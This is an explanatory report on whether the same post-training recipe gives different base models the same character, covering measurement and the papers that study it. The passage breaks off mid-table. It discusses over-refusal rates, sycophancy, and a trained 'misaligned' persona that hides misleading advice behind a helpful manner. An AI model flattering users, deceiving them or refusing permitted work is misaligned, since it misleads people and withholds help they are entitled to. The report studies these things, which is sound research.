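# Does the same alignment training give different base models the same character?

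## Base models, training recipes and what counts as the same character

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Developers first train the network on a very large body of text, which yields a base model. They then train it further, in a stage called post-training, to answer questions, follow instructions, decline some requests and keep a recognisable manner. Developers use this stage to try to settle the model's character, meaning what it refuses, how it speaks, how readily it flatters and which values it puts first.

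Developers replace their base models regularly, and a company that likes its current assistant's character will want the next one to share it. The obvious way to try is to repeat the same post-training on the new base model, but only experiments can show whether that works. Base models differ in their pretraining text, size and architecture (the layout of the network), so each has its own tendencies before post-training begins. Post-training might erase those tendencies, or it might change the model's surface behavior and leave many of them in place.

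### From base model to assistant

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes three training stages that most modern language models go through. The first, pretraining, teaches the network only to continue text. A base model can therefore respond to a question with more questions, because exam papers and web pages often list questions one after another. Yang and colleagues had to filter out such output when they tested base models.

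The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer collects pairs of instructions and good responses and trains the model to reproduce the responses. After this stage the model behaves like an assistant, though not always a polished one.

The last stage is preference optimization, which works from comparisons: two responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. There are two common ways to use them. In the older one, the developer trains a separate reward model on the comparisons until it can score any response, and then uses a reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO to push the assistant towards high scores. A KL penalty, a term that punishes the assistant for moving away from the model it started as, usually keeps this push in check. The newer way, direct preference optimization (DPO), needs no reward model. For a prompt x with preferred response y⁺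 and rejected response y⁻, it minimises

loss = −log σ( β [ log π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a response, π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the model from the start of the stage, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model can drift from the copy. The loss falls when the model raises the probability of the preferred response, relative to the copy, by more than it raises that of the rejected one.

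The frozen copy matters for character because both DPO and the KL penalty set their target relative to the starting model, so in principle the same comparisons train two different starting models towards different end points.

Constitution-based training uses the same stages but gets its data from a different source. The developer writes principles, and a language model uses them to write, revise or rank responses, which become the training data for SFT or preference optimization. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reproduces an interview in which Amanda Askell of Anthropic described a version for training character. She said the model writes the queries, answers them and ranks its own answers against a list of traits, with no human data.

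### What "the same recipe" can mean

A recipe is a fixed post-training procedure, defined by its data, objectives, order of stages and settings. Researchers and companies use "same recipe" more loosely, and the evidence is hard to interpret without knowing which sense they mean.

In the strict sense, the same alignment training means that every model sees identical data under identical settings. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) used this approach on six versions of a partly pretrained model with a billion parameters. The versions differed only in the last 500 million tokens (word fragments) of pretraining. Each was then trained on the same 100,000 supervised fine-tuning (SFT) examples and 60,000 preference pairs, with the same optimizer settings. Any difference between the final models must therefore come from that last stretch of pretraining or from chance.

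In a looser sense, training is the same if the procedure is fixed, even if each model writes part of its own training data and these on-policy data therefore differ between starting models. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) used the same constitutions and steps for three open models, including Llama and Qwen, but each model supplied its own rejected responses and later wrote 12,000 transcripts about itself to train on. The data also differ between models when reinforcement learning rewards answers that the model has just produced. It is unclear whether training on a model's own output makes the resulting characters more or less alike. A model's quirks can feed back into its data and grow, but when its default responses serve as the rejected ones, training also pushes directly against those quirks.

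In the loosest sense, two models receive the same alignment training if they are trained to follow the same written principles. OpenAI, for instance, trains its models to align with a published "Model Spec" of desired behaviour. Such a document does not fix the examples, the judge or the algorithm. A developer who uses it with a new base model and rebuilds everything else has repeated the recipe only in this loose sense, so experiments with identical data offer them only indirect guidance.

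### Four measurable parts of character

In this report, character means a model's stable dispositions across situations. No single test measures all of it, but researchers measure parts of it. Four parts have enough evidence to compare: refusals, persona, sycophancy and value priorities.

A single refusal rate doesn't show both how often a model refuses harmless requests (over-refusal) and how often it complies with harmful ones. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both rates in 21 open models and found almost no correlation between them (r = −0.03). On one benchmark, Llama-3-8B refused 11% of harmless prompts and produced unsafe content for 0.3% of harmful ones. Airavata, an Indian model, refused 41% of the harmless prompts but complied with 12% of the harmful ones. Two models with the same overall refusal rate may therefore have quite different characters.

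The scoring also introduces error. Lu and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if one of ten stock phrases, such as "I cannot", appeared in its first 300 characters. They checked this against WildGuard, a classifier that reads the whole response, and the two agreed on 97–99% of cases. But *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that WildGuard matched the majority verdict of three human annotators on 89.5% of responses to a deliberately tricky set of prompts. Gaps of a few points between studies that use different detectors therefore deserve little weight.

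A model's persona is the way it speaks. Maiya and colleagues measured it by giving a model two single-word traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and telling it to choose one and adopt it without saying which. A second model then read the response and judged which trait it showed. The researchers used 25,000 of these comparisons, covering about 150 traits, to compute Elo scores, which rank the traits by wins and losses as in chess. By this measure, two models have similar personas if their trait rankings are similar. The method depends on the judge model, and Maiya and colleagues call for checks with human raters.

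Training can reduce sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and affirm what they believe, on one test and increase it on another, so anyone who claims that a recipe "makes models sycophantic" needs to say which test they used. Yang and colleagues measured how often three families of open models dropped a correct answer when the user pushed back, and how often they sided with an opinion the user had stated. They also tested for excessive validation in personal advice. In the small model SmolLM3, SFT lowered the rate of abandoned correct answers from 66% to 53%, but raised agreement with users' opinions from 71% to 92% and the advice score from 41% to 77%. The other two families showed the same split. Similarly, *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that the ranking of which models give way most when a user states an opinion is almost unrelated to the ranking when a user disputes an answer.

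To measure value priorities, *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers. If a model matches the first group on n₁ questions and the second on n₂, its agreement score is n₁/(n₁ + n₂), so 0.5 means it leans toward neither group. This score reflects opinions more than priorities. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) comes closer to measuring priorities by giving models dilemmas in which values conflict. Each choice counts as a win for the values behind the chosen action and a loss for the values behind the other, and Elo scores again give the ranking. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes the full set as 3,000 dilemmas covering 16 values.

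Asking models about themselves would be much easier than observing their behaviour, but the answers are weak evidence. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both placed privacy 14th when *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* asked them to compare values directly, and first when they had to choose in dilemmas. Many questionnaires come from human psychology, so *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested whether this was the problem by using 300 new items about things language models do, such as adding disclaimers. Each model answered very consistently, yet the average correlation between its self-description and human ratings of its behaviour was 0.09. For caution it was −0.14, even though human raters and judge models largely agreed on which models were cautious. Only wordiness showed a moderate correlation, and that estimate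 was uncertain. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) also found that self-reports predicted behaviour poorly in scenarios built to mirror the questionnaire statements.

Self-reports can predict a model's behaviour in some cases. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about one specific behaviour at a time. When the questions and the test were in the same conversation, the answers predicted the models' behaviour, with a correlation of 0.47 for sycophancy. When they were in separate conversations, the link collapsed for sycophancy but survived for implicit bias. Much of the apparent self-knowledge therefore seems to come from having the earlier answers in the model's input. Since character is supposed to hold across conversations, behaviour is a better measure of it than self-reports.

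### Two bases crossed with two recipes

If a developer applies one recipe to two base models and their refusal rates end up ten points apart, we can't tell whether that gap is large without knowing how much a different recipe would have changed the rates. Answering the question therefore requires at least two base models and two recipes, with each recipe applied to each model.

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested where cognitive biases such as the framing effect come from. They fine-tuned each of two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, a method they called cross-tuning. If the biases come from the instruction data, models that share a dataset should have similar biases; if they come from pretraining, models that share a base should, and a mixed pattern would suggest a more complicated explanation.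 They concluded that the biases come mostly from pretraining.

The table uses invented refusal rates to show how to read the result. It gives two versions of base B, which differ only in the refusal rate for recipe 2.

| | Recipe 1 | Recipe 2 | Effect of changing the recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base A | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Base B, effects add | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Base B, effects interact | 70% | 20% | 50 points |

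If the last cell is 50%, the two effects add. Base A refuses ten points more than base B under either recipe, and recipe 1 produces twenty points more refusal than recipe 2 on either base. The recipe has the larger effect, and a developer who knows three of the figures can predict the fourth.

If that cell is 20%, the prediction fails. Switching from recipe 1 to recipe 2 now lowers base A's figure by 20 points and base B's by 50. The gap between the bases is 10 points under recipe 1 and 40 under recipe 2, so a researcher who tried only recipe 1 would conclude that the base hardly matters, while one who tried only recipe 2 would conclude that it matters a lot. The recipe's effect depends on the base, which statisticians call an interaction. Averaging the two drops would give a recipe effect of 35 points, which is wrong for both bases.

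The effect of a training method can depend on the base model. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) reports results for models that take both images and text and were trained to decline questions that an image cannot settle. After SFT or ORPO, another preference method, every model declined between 84% and 95% of the time in the basic test condition. After DPO, the rate was 31% for one model, 40% for another and 89% for a third. The rates after SFT may be similar partly because rates close to 100% leave little room for models to differ.

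OLMo and T5 differ in both architecture and pretraining data, so even a clean base-model effect in a two-by-two comparison cannot show which difference is responsible.

### Instruction-tuned starting models and random seeds

Many studies that seem to compare base models actually start from releases that the maker has already instruction-tuned, because these are easy to obtain and already behave like assistants. Maiya and colleagues did so for all three of their models. A trait that survives the new recipe may therefore come from the maker's post-training rather than from pretraining. And if two models end up alike, that may be because their makers had already trained them towards the same helpful assistant.

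Liu and colleagues tested how much the starting model matters by running the same training on base models and on their instruction-tuned versions. After SFT alone, agreement scores differed by only 0.02 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. They differed more after DPO or reinforcement learning, probably because the instruction-tuned models started with opinions that were, on average, nearly twice as strong as those of base models that had received SFT on balanced data. The confound is therefore most serious for studies that rely on preference optimization, such as *Open Character Training*, which begins with DPO.

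The other problem is that results vary by chance between training runs. A random seed is a number that fixes arbitrary details of a run, such as the order of the examples. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same models on the same data with five different seeds and measured what share of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, the share ranged from 73% to 82% depending on the seed. That nine-point spread is almost as large as the base effect in the invented table. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* that changing only the pretraining seed also changes which harmful prompts a model refuses after the same safety training. With one run per combination, a researcher can easily mistake a chance difference for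 a difference in character, which is why Itzhak and colleagues trained every combination with three seeds.

### Three possible answers

One answer is that sufficiently thorough post-training gives different base models the same character. Another is that the base model's inclinations survive post-training, which mostly changes how they show. A third is that the outcome depends on the trait and the training stage, so the same recipe can make two models alike in some respects and leave them different in others.

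## The case that the recipe decides

Base models learn from text by many kinds of writers, so they can continue a page in the voice of a pedant, a flatterer or a nurse. A model's character is then largely the voice it uses when the prompt doesn't call for another. This default voice differs between models, but post-training is meant to change it. If a developer describes one character in detail, and every training example moves the model towards that description, models that started out different should end up alike.

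This argument applies only to training that spells out the wanted character and keeps to it in every example. If the examples never touch on a trait, training leaves each model's default for that trait unchanged, and the models may still differ there. The argument also implies that the old character should not return when a user tries to bring it back.

### How Open Character Training works

Maiya and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct test. They described eleven characters and trained each one into Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B (the last number is the model's size in billions of parameters). Some characters are matters of style, such as the sarcastic, poetic and nonchalant ones. Others concern values, including a "loving" assistant that puts human flourishing first and a "misaligned" one that hides harmful advice behind a helpful manner.

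The first step is to write a constitution, which here means a list of about ten statements in the first person. In the humorous assistant's list, for example, the assistant says it is willing to tease people gently if it stays respectful. Maiya and colleagues revised the wording after testing early models, so the final constitutions already suit the method.

The next step is distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher. All three students had the same teacher, GLM 4.5 Air. The researchers gave the teacher the constitution, told it to play that character and collected its answers to a set of prompts. Some prompts came from LIMA, a general-purpose dataset. The researchers wrote others to bring out particular statements in the constitution and used a larger Llama model to generate more of these. Each student answered the same prompts without seeing the constitution, and the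 researchers then used DPO to train it to prefer the teacher's answers to its own.

DPO's frozen copy could preserve the differences between the starting models, but two features of the recipe work against that. The student's own answers are the rejected ones, so a formal model trains away from formality and an excitable one away from excitement, while both train towards the same teacher. Maiya and colleagues also changed what the student minimises:

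loss = DPO loss − 0.1 · log π(y⁺|x) + KL penalty

The middle term rewards the student for giving the teacher's answer y⁺ a high probability, however probable that answer was at the start. This is ordinary SFT on the teacher's answers, at a tenth of full weight. The KL penalty opposes this term and limits how far the recipe pushes the student towards the teacher.

In the next step, which Maiya and colleagues call introspection, the distilled student generates its own training data. It answers ten prompts about itself, such as a request for a long encyclopedia-style biography, 1,000 times each. It also generates 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. These transcripts are meant to fill in details that the constitution leaves out. The nonchalant Llama, for instance, wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". Training ends with one pass of SFT on all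 12,000 transcripts.

Training on self-written data could make the models diverge again, but each student writes its transcripts only after distillation has made it more like the shared teacher. This limits how much of its original manner the transcripts can contain.

This training is fairly light because in both stages the researchers train only a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and leave the original weights fixed. If the models converge with this little training, a developer who retrains the whole network could expect at least as much convergence.

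### Three models with similar trait rankings

To see whether the models converged, Maiya and colleagues compared the models' trait rankings from the test in which each model silently chooses between two traits. The prompts were real user requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Each trait came up in roughly 330 comparisons. They also repeated the test with three different instructions, asking the model to pick the trait it would most like to adopt, the one that felt most like itself, or either one at random.

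Before training, the three models had different manners. Qwen favoured being methodical and formal, while Llama more often chose to be colloquial. Gemma leaned towards being excitable and enthusiastic, and its top-ranked trait under the first instruction was "anxious". The average rank correlation between the models, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones, rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution.

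The formula for rank correlation gives a better sense of the size of that change. If d is the difference between a trait's positions in two rankings of n traits, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

With 150 traits, a correlation of 0.44 means that a trait's rank typically differs by about 46 places (root-mean-square) between two models. At 0.87 the typical difference is about 22 places, compared with 61 for two unrelated rankings. The models had become much more alike, but a trait could still easily rank 20th in one and 40th in another.

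Changing the constitution also changed the model's character, as we would expect if the recipe decides it. In Llama, the loving and flourishing constitutions both suppressed traits such as arrogance, but the flourishing one moved the model further towards ethics and away from sycophancy. The misaligned constitution reversed the pattern, making the model more argumentative and less remorseful. None of the constitutions lists traits to avoid, so the models seem to have generalised from a description of what to be.

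Part of the rise from 0.44 to 0.87 may be a measurement effect. Before training, most traits scored close to 1,000 Elo points, and traits with nearly equal scores can swap places by chance. Training spread the scores out, which made the rankings more stable. That would raise the correlation between models even if their preferences had not moved closer. Testing each untrained model twice and correlating the two rankings would show how much this matters.

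The choice of persona probably also helped the rankings match. The makers of all three models had already trained them as helpful assistants, so a loving character required only a small change. Matching rankings for the sarcastic or misaligned character would be stronger evidence that the recipe decides.

The judge is another weak point, because GLM 4.5 Air wrote the students' training answers and also classified which trait a response showed. If it uses "gentle" in an unusual sense, the students will have learned that sense and the judge will have labelled it gentle.

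The trait a model chooses from a pair is also only an indirect measure of its behavior. When asked where to buy steroids, the sarcastic, caring, poetic and casual versions of Llama all declined to help. The training had changed the style of their answers but not the decision to refuse. Similar trait rankings are therefore weak evidence that two models refuse the same requests. Whether a model believes in its trained character or merely performs it is a separate question.

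### What survived in Qwen, Llama and Gemma

Another experiment by Maiya and colleagues tested whether the old character would come back. The untrained model answered a question in its usual voice, and the trained model then answered the follow-up "Tell me more". A model with a shallow character should slip back into the old voice after reading the first answer. A separate classifier read the second answer and guessed which of the eleven personas it came from. The table gives the classifier's F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into one number with a maximum of 1.

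| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| After distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| After distillation and introspection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The extra stage halved the gap between the best and worst models, from 0.18 to 0.09, which fits the idea that thorough training reduces differences between models. But Qwen ranked last both before and after that stage, and after the full recipe it was only about as recognisable as Gemma had been after distillation alone. The scores also measure only how clearly each model displays its persona, not whether two models display it in the same way.

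In *Opening the black box of character training*, Lambert (2025) reported the same difference from working on the project. Lambert writes that character is easy to imprint and that the hard part is making data that match the developer's intentions, but that Qwen's "much more rigidly defined" personality is harder to edit out than Llama's or Gemma's. The post gives no separate measurement of this, but the follow-up scores and the results for activation steering are consistent with it. Activation steering changes a model's internal signals while it runs, without changing its weights. When the researchers told the models to drop any role-play, steered personas held up fairly well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen.

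The effect of training the misaligned persona can be measured without a judge model. Under its constitution, the assistant should give information that sounds plausible but may mislead, and many of its training examples contain subtly wrong answers. Maiya and colleagues ran standard multiple-choice tests before and after the training, covering common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), school science (ARC Challenge) and exam questions in many subjects (MMLU).

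| Score before → after misaligned training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 45.9 → 34.1 | 54.7 → 35.6 | 43.9 → 35.8 |
| ARC Challenge | 59.2 → 41.9 | 59.0 → 52.7 | 59.0 → 49.3 |
| MMLU | 67.4 → 53.9 | 74.1 → 73.5 | 60.6 → 56.8 |

On TruthfulQA, the models began up to 11 points apart and finished within 2 points of each other, as the argument predicts. On ARC Challenge, the three models had nearly the same score before training, but the same recipe left them up to 11 points apart, with standard errors of about 1.5 points. Llama lost far more than Qwen on MMLU as well. Multiple-choice scores reflect both willingness to mislead and loss of ability, so the gap is not purely a difference in character. Still, someone who tested only TruthfulQA would have concluded that the starting model made no difference.

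### Big Five traits in larger models

None of these three models has more than 8 billion parameters, and developers care most about much larger ones. *Persona Cartography* (2026) applies the method to Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with up to 32 billion parameters. It trains the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) instead of whole personas, with one adapter to strengthen each trait and one to weaken it. The teacher writes both the preferred and the rejected answers, so the preference data no longer depend on the student.

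In Llama 3.1 8B, each of the ten adapters changed the trait it was trained to change more than any other. Replacing the teacher with DeepSeek-V3.2 made little difference, which suggests that the written description matters more than which model acts it out. The method could also counter a quirk of the Gemma family. Gemma 3 27B tends to express frustration, even desperation, over puzzles it cannot solve, and the adapter that weakens neuroticism reduced this.

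The evidence on whether different model families end up with the same character is weaker than the range of models suggests. The researchers ran their full evaluation, in which a judge model rated free-form answers, only on Llama. They tested the other families mainly with a multiple-choice personality questionnaire, and such self-descriptions are a poor guide to behaviour.

The training recipe can also decide part of a model's character without its developer intending it. As a control, the researchers trained an adapter on a constitution that told Llama not to vary on any of the five traits. This adapter changed how often the model apologised for a correct answer after the user wrongly objected, by almost as much as the adapter for high agreeableness did.

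The same team found one starting model on which the standard recipe failed. This model had been trained only on text written before 1930, so it had no concept of AI assistants and often misinterpreted modern phrasing. When asked how to stay calm before a deadline, it recommended thinking seriously about death. After the team rewrote the constitution, the prompts and the teacher's instructions in period language, some of the adapters worked and others did not. The argument that the recipe decides therefore holds only if the starting model already has the concepts the description relies on, as any two modern models probably do.

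### Stances copied from a dataset

The experiments so far started from instruction-tuned models, apart from the one on old texts. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) used base versions of Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion. It retrained all the weights on either WildChat or Alpaca, two common SFT datasets. WildChat, the source of the prompts in the trait test, contains answers from GPT-3.5. Alpaca contains instructions and answers that an older OpenAI model generated.

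Neither dataset was designed to teach political opinions, but both contain them. Bhatia and colleagues searched each dataset for conversations on eleven contested topics, including abortion, immigration and the death penalty. In WildChat, 72% of these conversations were neutral, and in a sample of the neutral ones, most were refusals to take a side. In Alpaca, 67% supported the position in question.

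To measure the models' own stances, the researchers asked 50 questions on each topic and collected five answers to each question. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that an answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. The researchers averaged these probabilities to get a stance profile. Two of the researchers checked 100 cases by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them.

Each model took on the profile of the dataset it was trained on. Asked whether to stop immigration, the smaller Qwen base model argued that immigration enriches communities. After training on WildChat, it said that as an AI it had no personal opinions and set out both sides. After training on Alpaca instead, it argued for welcoming people. Across the eleven topics, WildChat raised the share of neutral answers by an average of 41 percentage points in the 3-billion Llama, 34 in the 4-billion Qwen and 30 in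 the 8-billion Qwen. Alpaca changed it by no more than 3 points in any model. Each model's final neutral share therefore differed by 32 to 38 points between the two datasets. With WildChat, the neutral share came close to its peak within the first tenth of training.

Preference optimization on standard data did much less. Bhatia and colleagues continued training on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, two widely used collections of preference pairs, and most stances changed only a little. But support for climate action rose 27 points with UltraFeedback, the largest change they list for that dataset on abortion, immigration and climate change. The effect is usually small because the preferred and rejected answers tend to differ in style but take the same side.

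The researchers then built preference pairs for 9,453 prompts, with one answer supporting a position and the other opposing it. Either answer could serve as the preferred one. They trained the WildChat-trained models on these pairs with PPO, DPO and SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no frozen copy of the model. When the preferred answers were supportive, the small Llama's support for immigration rose by 53 points under DPO and 15 under SimPO, and did not change under PPO. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the PPO result to its KL penalty, and a weaker penalty did allow more change. But DPO also used a learning rate twenty times that of the other two, so the gap may be due as much to the settings as to the algorithms.

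### Where the two families end up

Two models that change by similar amounts can still end up with different stances if they started with different ones. *Value Drifts* reports only the changes, but for some topics they are large enough to show roughly what the stances were. On abortion, for example, later DPO training cut the neutral share by 86 points in the small Llama and 88 in the small Qwen, so the share must have been at least that high beforehand. The ranges in the table come from this kind of arithmetic.

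| Stance on abortion | Llama 3 3B | Qwen 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, base model | 13–27% | 30–42% |
| Neutral, after SFT on Alpaca | 23–37% | 34–46% |
| Neutral, after SFT on WildChat | 86–100% | 88–100% |
| Supportive, after WildChat and DPO towards support | 84–98% | 85–97% |
| Opposed, after WildChat and DPO towards opposition | 90–100% | 62–74% |

The first four rows fit the view that the recipe decides. Llama started lower than Qwen, but both were almost entirely neutral after training on WildChat. After that training, the two models differ by at most 14 points, while switching from WildChat to Alpaca changes each model by more than 50. DPO towards support then brought both to nearly the same result.

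Llama and Qwen began DPO towards opposition with similar stances and trained on the same pairs, yet Llama ended at least 16 points more opposed to abortion than Qwen. Averaged over all eleven topics, DPO towards support raised the supportive share by 42 points in Llama and 44 in Qwen. DPO towards opposition raised the opposed share by 49 points in Llama but only 23 in Qwen, and Qwen moved less on every topic.

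This comparison rests on one small model from each family, so size or chance may account for some of the gap. It also covers only models trained on WildChat, because the paper prints identical DPO figures for both families after Alpaca. Bhatia and colleagues explain uneven results by saying that DPO strongly amplifies a stance the model already takes fairly often after SFT but only partly instils one it rarely takes. This cannot fully explain the abortion results, because both models rarely expressed opposition after SFT. Qwen was still harder to move in that direction, for some reason that did not show in its answers after SFT.

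## The case that the base model's inclinations survive

Qwen's resistance to DPO towards opposition is easier to understand if post-training only adjusts tendencies that a model already has. In that case, two models with different initial tendencies would still differ after the same training.

This argument rests partly on the mathematics of the KL penalty and partly on experiments that cross base models with training data.

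### What a KL penalty preserves

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty maximises

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

As before, π is the model in training and π₀ is the frozen copy. KL(π ‖ π₀) is zero when the two give every answer the same probability and grows as they diverge, and β sets the price of diverging. The maximum lies at

π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where r(x,y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x. The ideal trained model therefore gives each answer its starting probability times exp(reward/β), and dividing by Z(x) makes the results sum to one. To see why, substitute π\* into the objective, which becomes β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π\*). Only the second term depends on π, and it is best when π equals π\*. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived DPO from this formula, so it describes the ideal result of DPO as well.

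*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) cites two reward models with different bases whose favourite answers to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" were "Love" and "Freedom". Suppose two language models only ever give one of these answers. Model A says "Love" with probability 0.40 and "Freedom" with probability 0.60, while model B says "Love" with probability 0.80 and "Freedom" with probability 0.20. Both are then trained with the same reward.

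| Probability of "Love" | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| "Love" earns 1 point more, β = 1 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| "Love" earns 1 point more, β = 0.1 | 0.99993 | 0.99999 |
| Equal rewards, any β | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| "Freedom" earns 1 point more, β = 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

For model A in the second row, the weight of "Love" rises to 0.40 × e = 1.09 and the weight of "Freedom" stays at 0.60, so the share of "Love" is 1.09/1.69, or 0.64.

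The odds of "Love" (its probability divided by that of "Freedom") start at 0.67 for model A and 4 for model B. The reward multiplies both models' odds by the same factor, so model B's odds are six times model A's in every row. In the last row, the two models therefore prefer different answers after identical training.

With β = 0.1, model A says "Freedom" about once in 14,700 answers and model B about once in 88,100, so no ordinary test would tell them apart. But if a later prompt pushed the odds back by the same factor, model A would again say "Love" 40% of the time and model B 80%.

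The formula also makes it harder to test whether the recipe's effect depends on the base model. In the second row, the reward multiplies the odds by the same amount for both models, but it raises model A's figure by 24 percentage points and model B's by 12. A researcher who compared percentages would report that the effect depends on the base.

A similar effect could explain the puzzle about Qwen and abortion. Suppose that after SFT one model opposes abortion in 1% of its answers and another in 0.2%. Bhatia and colleagues collected 250 answers per topic, so they would have seen two or three such answers from the first model and perhaps one from the second. If DPO then multiplied both models' odds of opposition by 1,000, opposition would rise to 91% and 67%, close to the results for Llama and Qwen. These starting rates are invented to fit the results, but the example shows that a difference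 too small to notice after SFT would be enough to produce the gap.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that a perfect reward model would not solve the problem. Under the usual model of human preferences, a one-point reward advantage for "Love" means that 73% of people prefer it. With β = 1, a model with no initial leaning would learn to say "Love" 73% of the time, but model A would end up saying it less often than that and model B more often.

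Xiao and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with a term that rewards varied answers and ignores the starting model. On the small model OPT-1.3B, this produced gibberish, with a perplexity (a measure of how unnatural the text is) above 2,300, compared with about 7 under the standard method. They then brought the starting model back, mainly to mark which responses looked like natural language. The revised method brought the models' preferences 29% closer to the reward model's in Llama-2-7B and 41% closer in OPT-1.3B, so most of the gap remained. A starting model's probabilities reflect both its command of language and its inclinations, so it is hard to preserve the language without also preserving the inclinations.

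The case of equal rewards may matter most for character. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, stress that when two answers earn the same reward, training leaves their relative probabilities where the starting model put them, and weakening the KL penalty doesn't change this. A reward for correct mathematics gives curt and warm correct answers the same score, so in the ideal case a curt model trained on this reward stays as curt as it was.

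When the reward does distinguish between two answers and the penalty is weak, training can overwhelm the base model's inclination. With β = 0.001, a reward gap of only 0.01 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer over the other by about 22,000. Whether the inclination remains visible then depends almost entirely on whether the reward distinguishes between the answers at all.

### Where real training departs from the formula

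The formula assumes that the network can represent any set of probabilities and that training continues until it finds the best one. It also treats each prompt separately, but a real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on one topic can change its answers on another.

More importantly, π₀ is usually the model after SFT, as Rafailov and colleagues specify, so the KL penalty preserves the differences that remain after SFT. These may be smaller than the differences between the base models, because SFT has no penalty for moving away from the base. With enough examples and training, its ideal end point is the distribution of the examples, whatever the starting model. If SFT has already made two models alike in some respect, a KL penalty in the next stage helps keep them alike.

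Some developers leave the penalty out. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open family of models, calls this common practice in reinforcement learning and reports that removing the penalty caused neither instability nor over-optimisation of the reward. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best penalty strength varies by subject, and that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in mathematics.

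Developers who keep the penalty may not get the one they intended. Computing it exactly would require a sum over every possible response, so training software estimates it from the responses the model produces. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared four estimators and found that only one pushes the model in the right direction on average. Another has no effect on average, so using it is equivalent to training without a penalty but with added noise. The version in GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, trained stably but does not optimise the stated objective. The sixfold ratio therefore probably won't hold exactly in a real model.

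Even without the penalty, reinforcement learning tends to keep a model close to its starting point. The model trains on its own answers, and the reward can only reinforce an answer the model has given. As Lambert explains, this keeps each update close to what the model already tends to say, while SFT trains it towards outside examples, however unlikely it was to produce them. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) tested this on language models and robot-control models. When a new task had several solutions, reinforcement learning tended to find one close to the original model, while SFT could end up arbitrarily far away.

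If this is right, a base model's inclinations should survive reinforcement learning better than they survive SFT. Evidence that they survive SFT would therefore support this side of the argument especially strongly, and the KL penalty could not explain their survival.

### Cross-tuning OLMo and T5

The cross-tuning study by Itzhak and colleagues offers evidence of this kind. It used only SFT, on two very different datasets. Flan collects more than 1,000 language-processing tasks in a single-question format, and the study cut it from 15 million examples to 350,000 to match the size of Tulu-2, which consists of conversations between a user and an assistant. The study trained OLMo-7B and T5-11B on each dataset with three seeds, producing twelve models.

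The researchers tested each model for 32 cognitive biases by comparing its answers to two versions of a question. In a test of anchoring, for example, the model plays a manager who must decide what share of some equipment to assign to a project. One version asks only for the share. The other first asks whether the manager intends to assign more than 74%, and a model with an anchoring bias will then choose a higher figure. The bias score runs from −1 to 1. A positive score means the model shifted its answer as people typically do, and a score within about 0.09 of zero is indistinguishable from no bias.

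Each model's 32 scores form a profile, and the researchers tested whether the profiles group better by base model or by dataset. They used the silhouette score, which compares a model's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group. The score is close to 1 when the groups are tight and well separated, and close to 0 when models are no closer to their own group than to the other. They repeated the analysis using scores for individual scenarios instead of one average per bias.

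| Silhouette score | One average per bias | Individual scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped by base model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
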